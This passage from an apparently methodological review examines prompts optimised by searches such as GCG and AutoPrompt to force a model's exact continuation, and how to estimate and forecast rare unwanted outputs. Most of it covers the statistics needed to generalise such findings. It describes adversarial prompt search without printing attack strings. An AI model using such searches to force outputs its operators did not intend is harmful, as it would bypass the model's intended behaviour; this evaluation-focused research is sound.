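These averages come from a very uneven distribution. Half of all tokens had 15 substitutes or fewer, and a prompt made up of such tokens would have at most about 120 neighbours. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar tokens had 512 substitutes on average, and word-like tokens had 238. Most neighbours therefore differ from the original prompt only in a filler token and keep its key tokens. People can partly identify the key tokens. When the four researchers marked the tokens that looked important for the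 continuation, the marked tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others.

Replacing single tokens can't reveal working prompts that have little in common with the one found. The original Wikipedia fragment is one such prompt. Repeating the search for the same target from different starting points would find more, but most studies keep only one prompt per target.

The prompts found by a search are also a biased sample of the prompts that work. GCG changes one token at a time, so it is unlikely to reach a prompt that requires two changes at once if either change alone makes the prompt worse.

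### What the settings decide

Some reported properties of optimised prompts follow from choices made before the search began, such as prompt length. Pruning removed about 19% of the tokens from the ten-token prompts for Pythia-6.9B, leaving about eight. If a prompt needs about eight tokens regardless of the length set for the search, pruning twenty-token prompts would have removed about 60%.

In 2023, Melamed and colleagues repeated their warm-started searches on Vicuna-7B using only tokens that occur in a collection of English text, which excluded about 15,000 of the model's 32,000 tokens. The restricted search came closer to the original prompt than the unrestricted search in about 56% of cases, which is not a significant difference. The search apparently uses the Cyrillic and accented fragments that make evil twins look so alien because they are available, not because they are needed.

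Melamed and colleagues also tried a fluency penalty, which serves the same purpose as the second term in *BayesPrompt*'s objective. The resulting prompts contained fewer strange tokens, but in about 70 of 100 cases they were further from the original prompt than those found without the penalty.

### Four studies of token order

Several groups have used different searches to examine whether optimised prompts depend on the order of their tokens, which makes this question a good test of how far findings carry over. According to Melamed and colleagues, *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) found that AutoPrompt's prompts were more sensitive to reordering than hand-written ones. Other studies have reached different results.

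| Study | Search | Effect measured after shuffling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishibashi and colleagues | AutoPrompt | Accuracy in judging whether one sentence follows from another | Optimised prompts suffer more than hand-written ones |
| Melamed and colleagues, 2023 | GCG | Divergence from the same prompt's outputs before shuffling | Depends on the model |
| Rakotonirina and colleagues, 2023 | AutoPrompt | Accuracy in fact retrieval | Optimised prompts keep 23% to 36% of their accuracy |
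| Rakotonirina and colleagues, 2024 | GCG | Overlap with the original continuation (BLEU) | 0.03 for optimised prompts, 0.02 for natural ones |

In the 2023 study by Melamed and colleagues, shuffling affected the natural prompt more than its optimised twin in nearly every pair on all seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The result was similar on Phi-2 and the opposite on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Melamed and colleagues attribute such differences to the model family. Instruction tuning might explain them just as well, since Pythia and Phi-2 are base models while Vicuna, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the Gemma version tested are instruction-tuned. The starting point of the search also has an effect. With a warm start, the natural prompt was the more sensitive one in fewer pairs on Vicuna-7B but in more on Gemma, where the share rose from 63% to 84%.

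Their test compares each prompt's outputs with those of its own shuffled version. A twin that imitates the original prompt badly can therefore count as robust, as long as shuffling it doesn't change its outputs much. Ishibashi and colleagues measured performance on a task instead, so the two studies could lead to different conclusions about the same prompts.

In their 2023 study, Rakotonirina and colleagues expected prompts that transfer well to other models to be less sensitive to order, but whether their figures support this depends on the measure. The prompts that transferred best, which BERT-base proposed and T5-large selected, had the same accuracy on BERT-base after shuffling as prompts found with BERT-base alone, 11.5%. They kept a larger share of their original accuracy (27.9% compared with 23.0%) only because they were less accurate to begin with (41.1% compared with 50.1%). These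 shares also varied by six or seven points from one random shuffle to the next. Prompts from T5-large alone kept the largest share, 36.0%, although they transferred poorly. Rakotonirina and colleagues leave open whether robustness to shuffling helps prompts to transfer.

A more consistent finding is that information is concentrated at the end of the prompt. Deleting a token near the end did the most damage to AutoPrompt's five-token prompts for fact retrieval, even on models that read text in both directions. This may be because the blank to be filled always came directly after the prompt. In their 2025 study, Melamed and colleagues deleted tokens from evil twins and found that one token, often a punctuation mark at the end, usually had far more influence than the rest. Together with the results on exact continuations, the evidence for this pattern covers two search methods and three kinds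 of target.

Two studies of fillers seem to conflict, but their results can both be true of the same prompts. In 2023, Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens of a prompt with a placeholder for unknown text. This generally changed the outputs more for optimised prompts than for natural ones, and on Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2 very few tokens of the optimised prompts could be replaced without any effect. They concluded that optimised prompts depend on all their tokens. A year later, Rakotonirina and colleagues found harmless substitutes for most tokens. But on average only 3% of the replacements they tried were harmless, so a single replacement chosen without regard to the prompt would nearly always do damage in their experiment too. Divergence also registers small shifts in probability that leave the most probable continuation unchanged.

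### Pruning ordinary sentences

Rakotonirina and colleagues also pruned the original Wikipedia fragments to find out whether ordinary text behaves in the same way. On Pythia-6.9B, more than 99.5% of the fragments could lose at least one token without changing the continuation. On average, 23.8 of 39.0 tokens (61%) were unnecessary. On the other five models, between 92% and 100% of fragments had unnecessary tokens. The remaining text was often a telegraphic list of words.

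This is an important control. Without it, one might think that ignoring part of the input was peculiar to gibberish, when in fact the model could do without far more of the natural prompts. But the comparison is uneven, because the natural prompts were about four times as long. Suppose that every token, in either kind of prompt, independently had a 12.3% chance of being removable. The share of prompts with at least one removable token would then be:

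ten tokens: 1 − (1 − 0.123)¹⁰ ≈ 73%

39 tokens: 1 − (1 − 0.123)³⁹ ≈ 99%

These are close to the observed figures of 73% for optimised prompts and over 99.5% for natural ones, so length alone could explain that difference. Length doesn't explain why pruning removed 61% of the tokens in natural prompts but only 19% in optimised ones.

Rakotonirina and colleagues recognised this problem and separately examined the last ten tokens of the natural prompts. Pruning removed at least one of these tokens in 95% of cases. However, about thirty other tokens come before them and may make them redundant, whereas an optimised prompt has only ten tokens in total. Natural prompts of ten tokens would be a fairer comparison.

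Optimised prompts may also be more sensitive to token removal because of how they are found. The continuation is by definition the model's most probable output after the natural fragment. The search looks for another string that produces the same words, and if it stops at the first one it finds, that string may make the continuation only slightly more probable than the alternatives. Removing a token would then be more likely to change the output, even if the model processed both kinds of text in the same way. One could check this by comparing how probable the continuation is after each kind of prompt.

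The control supports the original finding about the last token. Shuffling all the tokens of the pruned natural prompts gave an average BLEU of 0.02, and shuffling all but the last gave 0.03. The difference is small but significant on every model except OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only tuned one.

All these fragments come from Wikipedia and break off in the middle of a sentence, unlike the messages people write to a chatbot. A pattern that is real in one dataset may not appear in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated a given unit in BERT. The sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, but sentences from another dataset that activated the same unit could have a different theme. Anyone who had looked at only one dataset would have been confident but wrong about what the unit represented.

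### Rare tokens

Optimised prompts and ordinary text differ in the tokens they contain. In 2025, Melamed and colleagues studied this in the two models whose training data they could inspect, Pythia-1.4B and the small model they had trained on children's stories. In ordinary language a few words are very common and most are rare, a pattern known as Zipf's law. The natural prompts roughly followed this pattern, but the optimised ones contained fewer very frequent tokens than it predicts, and more tokens that are rare in the training data.

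Normalised entropy expresses how evenly a collection of text uses its tokens. With K different tokens, of which token i makes up a share fᵢ of the total, it is:

−(f₁ log f₁ + … + f_K log f_K) / log K

The value is 1 if all K tokens are equally frequent and lower if a few dominate. It was 0.80 for natural prompts and 0.93 for optimised ones in Pythia, and 0.71 and 0.90 in the story model.

The optimised prompts may contain many rare tokens because models are more sensitive to them, but a simpler explanation is that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so any method that ignores frequency will mostly pick rare ones. Where a position can hold almost any token, as with fillers, nothing in the search favours a common one. Comparing the optimised prompts with strings drawn at random from the vocabulary would show how much of the effect arises this way, but Melamed and colleagues compared them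 only with natural prompts and the training data.

Other search methods do not necessarily return rare tokens. The search Deng and colleagues used favoured ordinary emphatic words, but their task was also different, which may be part of the reason.

The two kinds of prompt are otherwise alike. Both depend heavily on one token, and their influential tokens are mainly nouns and punctuation.

### Existence and frequency

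An optimised prompt proves that an input with a certain effect exists, but not how often people would type such an input. The five-token templates that Kervadec and colleagues found on OPT-350M had an average perplexity of about 40,900, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 1 in 40,900 per token. If people's text followed the model's probabilities, one particular such string would turn up about once in 10²³ attempts. That string or any of 2,500 equally probable neighbours would turn up about once in 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts.

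An output found with an optimised prompt may still be common in normal use, because ordinary questions can lead to it too. How often it appears there depends almost entirely on inputs that the search did not cover. For a developer worried about people running their own searches, what matters is whether a prompt that produces the output exists, but estimating how many ordinary users will see the failure requires knowing how often it occurs.

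In principle, a search can help with this. Let p(x) be the probability that a user sends input x, and q(x) the probability that some other procedure generates it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, start from the standard identity of importance sampling:

P(output t when x comes from p) = average, over x drawn from q, of [p(x)/q(x)] × 1[the model outputs t]

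The last factor is 1 if the model gives output t and 0 otherwise. Suppose a procedure generates certain inputs 10,000 times as often as users do, so each success counts for 1/10,000. If 30 out of 1,000 generated inputs produce t, the estimate is 0.03 × 1/10,000, or three in a million. One would need to draw about a million inputs directly from users to see three cases.

The weights require q(x), the probability that the search produces prompt x, which is unknown for an ordinary search. GCG draws its candidates at random, so q(x) is a sum over all the sequences of draws that could lead to x. Repeating the search doesn't give a usable estimate, because there are so many working prompts that the same one will hardly ever come up twice. The identity also requires that the search can produce every input that has the effect and a non-zero probability under p. If the search never reaches some of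 these inputs, the estimate will be too low, and this can't be detected from the prompts it did find.

Wu and Hilton avoid the problem by turning GCG into a random walk. At each step they use the gradient to propose a replacement for one token, and the Metropolis–Hastings rule to decide whether to accept it. The rule ensures that in the long run each input appears in proportion to p(x) × exp(s(x)/T), where s(x) is the model's score for the target token and T is a constant that sets how strongly the walk favours high scores. This gives q(x) up to a constant factor, which they estimate from the same samples.

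### How accurate the estimates are

Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a rare token is a model's most probable next token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, which were small enough to measure the true frequencies by brute force. They chose eight artificial kinds of input, such as random Spanish words or fragments of Python code ending in a colon. For each kind, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs and counted how often each token was the most probable next token. They generally picked 256 tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and used about 65,000 model runs for each estimation method, so few that simple counting would almost always give zero.

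The random walk was one of four methods. Another importance-sampling method also used gradients but chose each token independently. A third, which involved no search, recorded the model's internal activations on random inputs, split each into two parts, recombined parts from different inputs, and counted how many combinations would give the target token. The fourth, a simple baseline, did hardly better than guessing. The published errors are squared differences between natural logarithms, which the table converts into factors. A typical error of 5 means an estimate is about five times too high or too low.

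| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

A fivefold error is tolerable when the frequencies span a factor of 10,000. But the accuracy varies between kinds of input. On the four-layer model, the random walk was typically off by a factor of 3 for one kind and more than 10 for another.

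The factors also make the methods look better than they are. Many raw estimates were zero because the walk never found an input that worked, and zero has no logarithm. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true frequencies of the other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know those frequencies in practice.

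They repeated the test on the same models and inputs without this adjustment, using an error measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Both importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Recombining activations never did, but it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method, which also works with activations, moves towards the rare output through a series of easier thresholds and multiplies the probabilities of passing each one. It was less biased than recombining activations, but its errors varied more from token to token. It was better or about equal when the error measure counted overestimates and underestimates the same, while recombining activations was better when underestimates counted for much more.

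A failed search also doesn't show that an output is rare. As an example, Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly work backwards from. No search would find an input that produces a given code, but we can easily estimate how often that code will appear, because all codes are about equally likely.

The inputs in these tests also differ greatly from ordinary text. Each token is drawn independently of the others, so p(x) is a product of known frequencies. What users write has no such formula, although Wu and Hilton suggest that a second language model could supply one. The outputs are single tokens, whereas the failures people worry about usually involve whole sentences or actions.

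### Forecasting the worst of many queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) work with whole queries and much larger models, and begin with samples instead of a search. For each query they calculate an elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows a certain unwanted behaviour. In most of their experiments the behaviour is one specific text, so this is the same quantity, P(d | p), that a search for a fixed continuation maximises. They ask how high this probability will get among n ordinary queries, rather than how high a search can push it.

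The forecasting method converts each elicitation probability P into a score, −log(−log P). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores should often rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extends it. Along the line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log P by the same factor. Suppose the best of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the best of 1,000 has one in 10,000. In base 10, −log P has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. The forecast for the best of 10,000 queries is then 2.7, or a probability of about 1 in 460, and for the best of 100,000 the probability is about 1 in 60.

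To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics and calculated the elicitation probabilities for two Claude models and their base versions. They then used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

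The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, which is much larger than the 72% suggests. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. As Jones and colleagues acknowledge, a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries were sampled.

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones. An optimised prompt comes from a different source, so it can't serve as one of the ten points. One could still use the fitted line to estimate how many ordinary queries it would take before one was expected to work as well. In the made-up example above, a prompt that succeeds half the time would match the best of about two billion queries. That estimate extrapolates over more than six powers of ten from the 1,000 queries the line is based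 on, whereas Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most three.

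## How many prompts and how many models a claim needs

How much a result could vary by chance depends on the number of prompts, the number of target outputs they were optimised to produce and the number of models. The usual formulas assume that the prompts were chosen at random. Failed searches are left out, and not at random, so the real uncertainty is larger than these formulas give.

### Error bars for small sets

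The simplest 95% interval for a share, s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), is unreliable near 0% and 100%. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that all 129 natural prompts they pruned for Pythia-12B could lose at least one token. The formula then gives 100% ± 0%, which wrongly implies that no exception could exist.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It consists of all the true shares that would make the observed share reasonably likely. With z = 1.96:

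centre = (s + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 129 out of 129, it runs from 97% to 100%. For the share of optimised prompts with a removable token, the pruning rate, the two methods almost agree:

| Model | Prompts | Pruning rate | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 104 | 27% | 18.5–35.5% | 19.4–36.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 208 | 73.2% | 67.2–79.2% | 66.8–78.8% |
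| Pythia-1.4B | 2,473 | 60% | 58.1–61.9% | 58.1–61.9% |

Researchers disagree about how to calculate confidence intervals for language models' test scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advised a simple method based on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied that many tests have too few questions for this method. They simulated models whose true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the simple method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals came closer to 95%, as did Bayesian intervals that started by assuming every accuracy was equally likely.

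Bowyer and colleagues accept that the simple formula works with thousands of questions. They decline to name a minimum number of questions because it depends on the case and is hard to know beforehand, and they note that the alternatives are just as easy to use. For pruning rates between 27% and 86%, the number of prompts matters far more than the choice of formula.

### Telling 60% from 70%

Suppose the true pruning rates of two models are 60% and 70%. A study has 80% power if it would find a statistically significant difference, at the usual 5% level, in 80% of repetitions. The number of prompts this takes on each model is:

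n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. None of the four sets that Rakotonirina and colleagues built for models of 6.9 billion parameters or more has as many as 353 prompts. With 115 prompts on each of two models, a rate of 60% on one could be reliably distinguished from the rate on the other only if the other were about 77% or higher, or about 42% or lower. At the implied 4.7 GPU-hours per kept prompt, finding 353 prompts for Pythia-12B would take about 1,660 GPU-hours.

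The two groups of prompts don't have to be the same size. About 180 prompts on a second model would be enough to detect the same ten-point difference when compared with the 2,473 prompts for Pythia-1.4B. The set for Pythia-6.9B is large enough, but the set for Pythia-12B is too small.

Smaller differences quickly become impractical to detect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. Telling 60% from 65% takes about 1,470 prompts per model. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference between two models that answer the same questions takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

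Getting more information from each prompt sometimes takes less work than finding more prompts. In one of Miller's examples, scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12, but rounding each one to 0 or 1 raises the variance to 1/4, so the same precision takes three times as many questions. A pruning test records only whether the continuation survived. Recording how far the continuation's probability fell might similarly reduce the number of prompts needed, though it would measure something slightly different.

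Repeating measurements on the same prompts helps less than adding new prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled each prompt ten times, which averages out the effect of any particular shuffle, but 104 prompts shuffled ten times are still 104 independent prompts. In Miller's example of repeated answers, asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and no amount of repetition can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

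### Shared targets

A comparison becomes more precise if both sides use the same target outputs, because some targets are easy for both and others are hard for both. Taking the difference for each target removes this shared variation. If the two results have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of r across n targets, then:

variance of the average difference = (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂) / n

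With rates of 60% and 70% and a correlation of 0.5, the study needs 177 shared targets, each with one prompt per side, instead of 353 separate targets per side. With a correlation of zero, pairing does not reduce the number of prompts needed.

Researchers can nearly always use this method to compare optimised and natural prompts on one model, since each optimised prompt has a natural counterpart with the same target. They often can't use it to compare models, and the six sets from Rakotonirina and colleagues have different targets by design. A researcher could give every model the same target text, but a sentence that is probable for one model may be improbable for another, and a pair is complete only if the search succeeds on both models.

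### Several prompts for one target

Running ten searches for one target is a cheap way to enlarge a set, but the resulting prompts may behave alike. Survey statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect. If each target has m prompts, then:

effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of total variance that comes from differences between targets. When ρ is zero, results from prompts for the same target are no more alike than results from prompts for different targets. When ρ is one, all prompts for a target give the same result, so extra prompts for that target add no information.

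Kervadec and colleagues kept about 174 optimised templates for 21 types of fact on OPT-350M, an average of 8.3 per type. They don't report ρ, but if it were 0.5, the 174 templates would be worth only 37 independent ones. They calculated intervals for the overlap between prompt types by resampling individual templates, which treats all 174 as independent. Resampling whole types of fact would account for the grouping and probably give wider intervals.

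Values of ρ vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on two benchmarks whose questions come in groups. It was about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of each school mathematics problem, and about 0.04 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. The 174 templates would be equivalent to 27 independent ones at the first value and 137 at the second. Miller found an intermediate case in MGSM, which has 250 questions, each in ten languages. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones.

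Even methods that account for grouping fail when there are only a few groups. Qiu drew 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from either 100 templates or ten. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time, and resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. On SWE-bench, when all 40 tasks came from a single project, intervals from resampling whole projects never contained the true score, because a sample with one group provides no information about how groups differ.

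Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from earlier results or a pilot study and widen the intervals accordingly, which brought their coverage back to between 93% and 98% for simple accuracy. A pilot for optimised prompts could run several searches for each of a few dozen targets. But Qiu also cites simulations of medical trials in which pilots were usually too small to estimate ρ precisely.

### The model as a fixed effect

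Prompts found on one model also form a single group, so they cannot show how much models differ. Psychologists have known about a version of this problem for half a century. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) explains it with a thought experiment that Clark used in 1973 and traces back to Coleman. An experimenter wants to show that nouns score higher than verbs on some task, picks a few of each, tests them on a group of people and gets a significant result. A second experimenter picks other nouns and verbs and gets a significant result in the opposite direction. Each result may be right for the words tested, but neither shows anything about nouns and verbs in general, because the statistics allowed for chance in the choice of people but not in the choice of words.

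A factor is a fixed effect if the claim concerns only the cases tested, and a random effect if those cases represent a larger population. Clark used the term "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" for analysing a factor as fixed and then generalising beyond the cases tested.

Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis*, extends the argument to everything researchers want to generalise over, including tasks and research sites. He argues that ignoring this variation can greatly increase the number of false positives and leads researchers to make broad claims that have little to do with their statistics. By the same reasoning, results from many prompts on one model support a claim only about that model. The 2,473 prompts for Pythia-1.4B show that its pruning rate is close to 60% for prompts of that kind, but adding more prompts would not provide evidence about other models.

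Studies of optimised prompts tend to use many stimuli (the prompts) but few subjects (the models). Kervadec and colleagues, for example, had hundreds of templates but two models. Brain imaging has the opposite problem. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* observes that most researchers would distrust a comparison between five people and five others, yet many make essentially the same mistake with the pictures or words they show.

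Recent papers treat language models differently in their analyses because they make different claims. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats questions as random and models as fixed, which suits its aim of ranking six particular models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends analysing differences item by item, so that the inference rests on the items instead of the few models tested. This works well for comparing two given models, but the conclusion then applies only to those two. *DEPART* (2026), which compares seven models in 54 languages, instead lets the effect of fertility (the number of tokens a tokeniser needs per word) vary randomly from model to model.

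### Six pruning rates

To generalise over models, a researcher has to count the variation between them. If a study tests n prompts on each of M models, the variance of the overall average is:

σ_b²/M + σ_w²/(Mn)

The between-model variance, σ_b², measures how much the models' true rates differ. The within-model variance, σ_w², measures how much results differ from prompt to prompt on one model, and for a yes-or-no result with a rate of p it equals p(1 − p). More prompts reduce only the within-model term.

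The six pruning rates that Rakotonirina and colleagues published are 60%, 73.2%, 86%, 60%, 60% and 27%. They average 61% with a standard deviation of 19.7 points, so the standard error is 19.7/√6 = 8.0 points. With only six values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57 instead of 1.96, so the interval extends about 21 points either way, from 40% to 82%. The intervals for the individual models extend 2 to 9 points either way.

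Pooling all 3,529 prompts and ignoring which model each came from would also give 61%, but with an interval of only 1.6 points either way. That interval would be right for this mixture of models, which is 70% Pythia-1.4B, but it is about 13 times too narrow for language models in general.

The random choice of prompts explains only about 3% of the variance between the six models' rates. Testing the same six models on unlimited prompts would narrow the interval only from ±20.6 points to ±20.4. Narrowing it to ±10 points would take about 18 models, and ±5 points would take more than 60.

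Even these figures are uncertain. The standard deviation is estimated from only six values, and its 95% interval runs from 12 to 48 points. Much of the standard deviation also comes from one model, OLMo-7B-Instruct. Without that model, the average rises to 68% and the standard deviation falls to 12 points.

The six models aren't a random sample, either. Rakotonirina and colleagues chose two families whose training data are public, and OLMo-7B-Instruct is a further-trained version of OLMo-7B. The interval from 40% to 82% is therefore valid only for a hypothetical population from which these six could have been drawn at random. If the families are the real units, there are only two averages, 73% for Pythia and 49% for OLMo, and the interval extends more than 150 points either side of their mean on a scale that runs only from 0 to 100.

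Some of the spread may also come from the different targets. Qiu illustrates this risk with SWE-bench Verified, where differences between software projects accounted for 3.4% of the variance in a typical system's results, but only 1.2% after adjusting for task difficulty.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose each new model costs C to set up and each prompt costs c. A budget of B then pays for M = B/(C + cn) models with n prompts each. Putting this into the formula for the variance gives:

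(σ_b² + σ_w²/n) × (C + cn) / B

Multiplied out, the expression has two parts that depend on n. One, σ_b²cn, grows with the number of prompts per model, and the other, σ_w²C/n, shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives:

n = √((σ_w²/σ_b²) × (C/c))

The budget doesn't appear in the result, so a richer laboratory should add models and leave the number of prompts per model alone.

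For a pruning rate of 60%, σ_w² is 0.24. The observed standard deviation of 19.7 points gives a σ_b² of about 0.039, so the ratio σ_w²/σ_b² is about 6.2. If adding a model takes as many resources as 50 prompts, n is √(6.2 × 50), or about 18. The table shows what the resources for 1,020 prompts would allow under these assumptions.

| Models | Prompts per model | Standard error | 95% interval, either way |
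|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 10 | 6.1 points | 13 points |
| 15 | 18 | 5.9 points | 13 points |
| 12 | 35 | 6.2 points | 14 points |
| 6 | 120 | 8.2 points | 21 points |
| 3 | 290 | 11.5 points | 49 points |
| 1 | 970 | 19.7 points | Impossible to calculate |

Anything from 10 to 35 prompts per model works about equally well. This wide range helps because the assumption that adding a model takes the same resources as 50 prompts is a guess. If it took the same resources as 500 prompts, the best number would be 56 prompts per model.

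The same arithmetic suggests that the existing study could have used far less computation. At the implied GPU-hours per kept prompt, finding 18 prompts on each of the six models would take about 360 GPU-hours, a tenth of what the full sets seem to have taken. The interval for the average would widen only from 21 points to 24. The saved hours could have been used for searches on other models, although the estimate for each model would have been very rough.

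Psychologists face the same choice between testing more people and running more trials per person. Jeff Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, simulated experiments by sampling from eight large sets of reaction times, covering 19 effects, and kept the total number of trials constant. For most effects, many participants with few trials each gave more statistical power than few participants with many trials each.

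### When a few prompts per model are too few

Rare effects are the clearest exception. If 1% of a model's optimised prompts have some property, a set of 18 will contain no example 83% of the time. A researcher needs about 300 prompts on that model for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Testing 15 models with 18 prompts each would probably turn up a few cases, but too few to show whether the property occurs in all the models or only one or two.

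Some quantities also can't be estimated from a handful of prompts. A probe that separates natural from optimised prompts needs enough examples to train on, so 18 would be of little use. *Balance of power* reports a comparable case from simulated experiments on effects that vary with the phase of a cycle. For a moderate effect, power was 22.5% with 30 participants doing one session each and 33.8% with 15 participants doing two each. The budget formula can mislead when the researcher has to fit a curve or train a classifier first, because it assumes a simple average.

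Large models call for more prompts per model because adding each model takes so many resources. If setting up a search on a very large model takes as many resources as running 5,000 prompts, the formula gives about 176 prompts for that model. But the formula minimises the error of an average over models, which may be the wrong target. Someone who wants to know about the largest models gains little from a precise average over small ones, and may learn more from 30 prompts on one large model. If 18 of the 30 had a removable token, the Wilson interval would be wide, from 42% to 75%, but would still rule out a rate like OLMo-7B-Instruct's 27%.

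Finally, there may not be enough independent models to add. We would learn more about Pythia from a fourth Pythia model but hardly anything about the differences between developers, so with F families the between-family variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/F. This uncertainty is smaller if the claim is about a short, finite list of families. When Qiu drew 40 SWE-bench tasks from eight of the ten projects that had enough tasks, the scores varied slightly less than with 40 tasks drawn at random, because covering eight of the ten projects multiplies the between-project term in the variance formula by 1 − 8/10. A study of eight out of ten existing open model families would get the same reduction for a claim about those ten, but none for a claim about language models in general, which also covers models that nobody has built yet.

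## Bias from keeping only the successful searches

Most studies of optimised prompts discard the searches that failed, and finding more prompts doesn't correct the resulting bias. Suppose a search succeeds on a share r of its targets. A share k of the prompts it finds have some property, and a share f of the missing prompts would have had it. The true share over all targets is rk + (1 − r)f, so the study overestimates it by:

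k − [rk + (1 − r)f] = (1 − r)(k − f)

The number of prompts doesn't appear in this formula, so running more searches doesn't reduce the bias. If r is 53%, k is 90% and f is 50%, the estimate is 19 points too high after either 1,200 searches or a million, although the confidence interval around it gets narrower.

### Which targets survive

Keeping only the successful searches over-represents short targets, because searches for them succeed far more often than searches for long ones. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou ran GCG with the same target sentences on four chat models, two sizes each of Vicuna and Llama 2. On the 7-billion-parameter versions, searches for targets of up to 10 tokens succeeded 91% of the time for Vicuna and 71% for Llama 2. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates were below 20% for Vicuna and below 10% for Llama 2. If half the targets were short and half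 were long, short ones would make up at least 82% of the successes on Vicuna and at least 88% on Llama 2.

Success also depended on where the text came from. The targets included 200 sentences each from Wikipedia, news headlines and company emails.

| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Company emails | Wikipedia's share of these successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 47% |
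| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 47% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 45% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 54% |

Wikipedia supplied a third of these targets but about half of the successes. That second proportion differed between the two Llama models, so their successful prompts correspond to different mixtures of target text, even though both models started with the same targets.

Cherepanova and Zou expected predictable targets to be easier. Success was higher on datasets whose text was more predictable on average, but they found no clear trend among individual targets.

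A strict success rule also discards near misses. In one search on Vicuna-7B, the target was a sentence about an album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. The search found a prompt that made the model write a sentence with the same opening, but about an album by another Russian band, so the result counted as a failure.

### A possible trace in the Pythia sets

The prompt sets that Rakotonirina and colleagues built in 2024 may show this kind of selection. The kept continuations average 9.4 tokens for Pythia-1.4B and 7.9 for Pythia-12B, which has a much smaller set. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 1.8 tokens. The lengths also vary less for Pythia-12B, with a standard deviation of 1.7 tokens compared with 2.7, as expected if long continuations had dropped out.

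But each model wrote its own continuations, so Pythia-12B may have written shorter ones. The average length before the search would help to decide between the two explanations, and checking it would take no new searches. If Pythia-12B's continuations averaged 9.4 tokens before the search, rather than 7.9, the search favoured short ones. The OLMo sets give little evidence that the search favours short continuations, because their average lengths are almost equal even though the set for OLMo-1B is more than four times as large as the one for OLMo-7B.

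Keeping only the successful searches may also directly inflate what researchers want to measure, the share of prompts with a removable token. If seven tokens are enough to produce a continuation, the other three positions can hold many different fillers, so a ten-token search has many ways to succeed, whereas there may be very few working prompts if all ten positions matter. Such a bias would fit the Pythia family, where the share rises as the sets get smaller, but not OLMo-7B-Instruct, which has the smallest set and the lowest share.

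### Checking for the bias

Researchers should first report how many searches they attempted on each model and how many failed. Without these numbers, readers cannot tell how large the bias might be.

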